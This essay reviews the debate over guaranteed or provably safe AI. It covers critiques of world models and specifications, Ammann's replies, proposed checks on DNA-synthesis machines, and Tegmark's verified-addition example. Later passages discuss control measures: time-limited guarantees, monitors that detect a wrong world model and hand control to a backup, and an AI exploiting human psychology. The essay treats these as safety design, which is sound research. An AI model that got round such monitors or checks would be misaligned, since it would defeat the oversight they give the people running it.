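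Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains the widely used Python testing tool Hypothesis, makes a related objection in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. Hatfield-Dodds sees a substantial gap at each step from the properties people want to the specification, then to the implementation, and then to reality. Hatfield-Dodds argues that a proof relative to a world model only moves the problem, because somebody still has to show that the model matches reality, and would rather spend the time analysing the threats directly. Hatfield-Dodds also objects that AI models are far too large to verify, but this applies less to Dalrymple and colleagues' proposal, in which the verifier can check a system's outputs instead of the system.

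Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every plan for safe AI depends on assumptions about the world. A world model at least makes these assumptions explicit, they argue, so regulators and the public can challenge them. They also point out that most other approaches need a formal statement of what the AI system should aim for. They expect AI to help write specifications, for instance by finding cases where two candidate specifications differ, as TiCoder does with programs.

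In a comment on Dickson's essay, Martinez Suñe objects to the claim that the proposal promises a failure rate of 0%. The specification can contain probabilities, so the guarantee may be that the risk of harm stays below some limit. This answers the charge of overconfidence, but someone still has to define harm before setting a limit on its probability.

Ammann, a co-author of the proposal, replies to the critics in *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, arguing that a world model can be correct without being exact. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is right whether the temperature is 20 or 40. If the model allows for everything that could really happen, even if it also allows for some things that couldn't, a system safe in every case the model allows is also safe in reality.

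The more possibilities a model allows, the fewer useful systems can pass a check against it. One commenter on Ammann's post asked how anyone would construct such a model of human psychology, or a specification that forbids an AI system from exploiting that psychology. A model in which people might respond to any sentence in any way would be safe to rely on, but no chatbot could pass.

Ammann suggests that even guarantees that hold only for a short time are useful. A system could run for a fixed period and then stop unless it passes verification again. Monitors could check for signs that the world model is wrong and switch control to a simpler backup system. Another commenter thought monitoring was an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if people believed they had a guarantee. That seems too harsh, because the guarantee depends on the world model being right, which is what the monitor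 checks. Relying on a monitor does mean that some of the safety comes from the monitor and the backup instead of the proof, and that both have to react in time.

The two sides also discuss different proposals for machines that synthesise DNA. Dickson argues that proving a sequence harmless would require simulating its effects on the human body, while in 2022 researchers had simulated only 20 minutes in the life of one very simple cell. A commenter on Dickson's essay replies that the proposal was to check narrower questions. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest both narrow and broad checks. Their examples include a machine that provably can't produce certain pathogens and an AI system that verifies, for any given sequence, that the risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. The first is closer to a parser, because people can list what the machine must reject, though it protects only against what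 is on the list. The second needs a definition of harm and a model of biology, so Dickson's objection applies to it in full.

People disagree much less about ordinary software. Hatfield-Dodds broadly supports using AI to write verified programs, though not as a substitute for other safety work. Dickson recommends verifying the code of AI systems that may soon run power plants and water treatment. In the talk *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark, another co-author of the proposal, describes a toy example in which a program extracted a neural network's learned method for adding numbers and rewrote it in Python. The researchers then proved in Dafny that the method works for all numbers. Tegmark takes this as evidence that provable safety is not impossible, but addition is one of the few tasks for which everybody already agrees on the specification.
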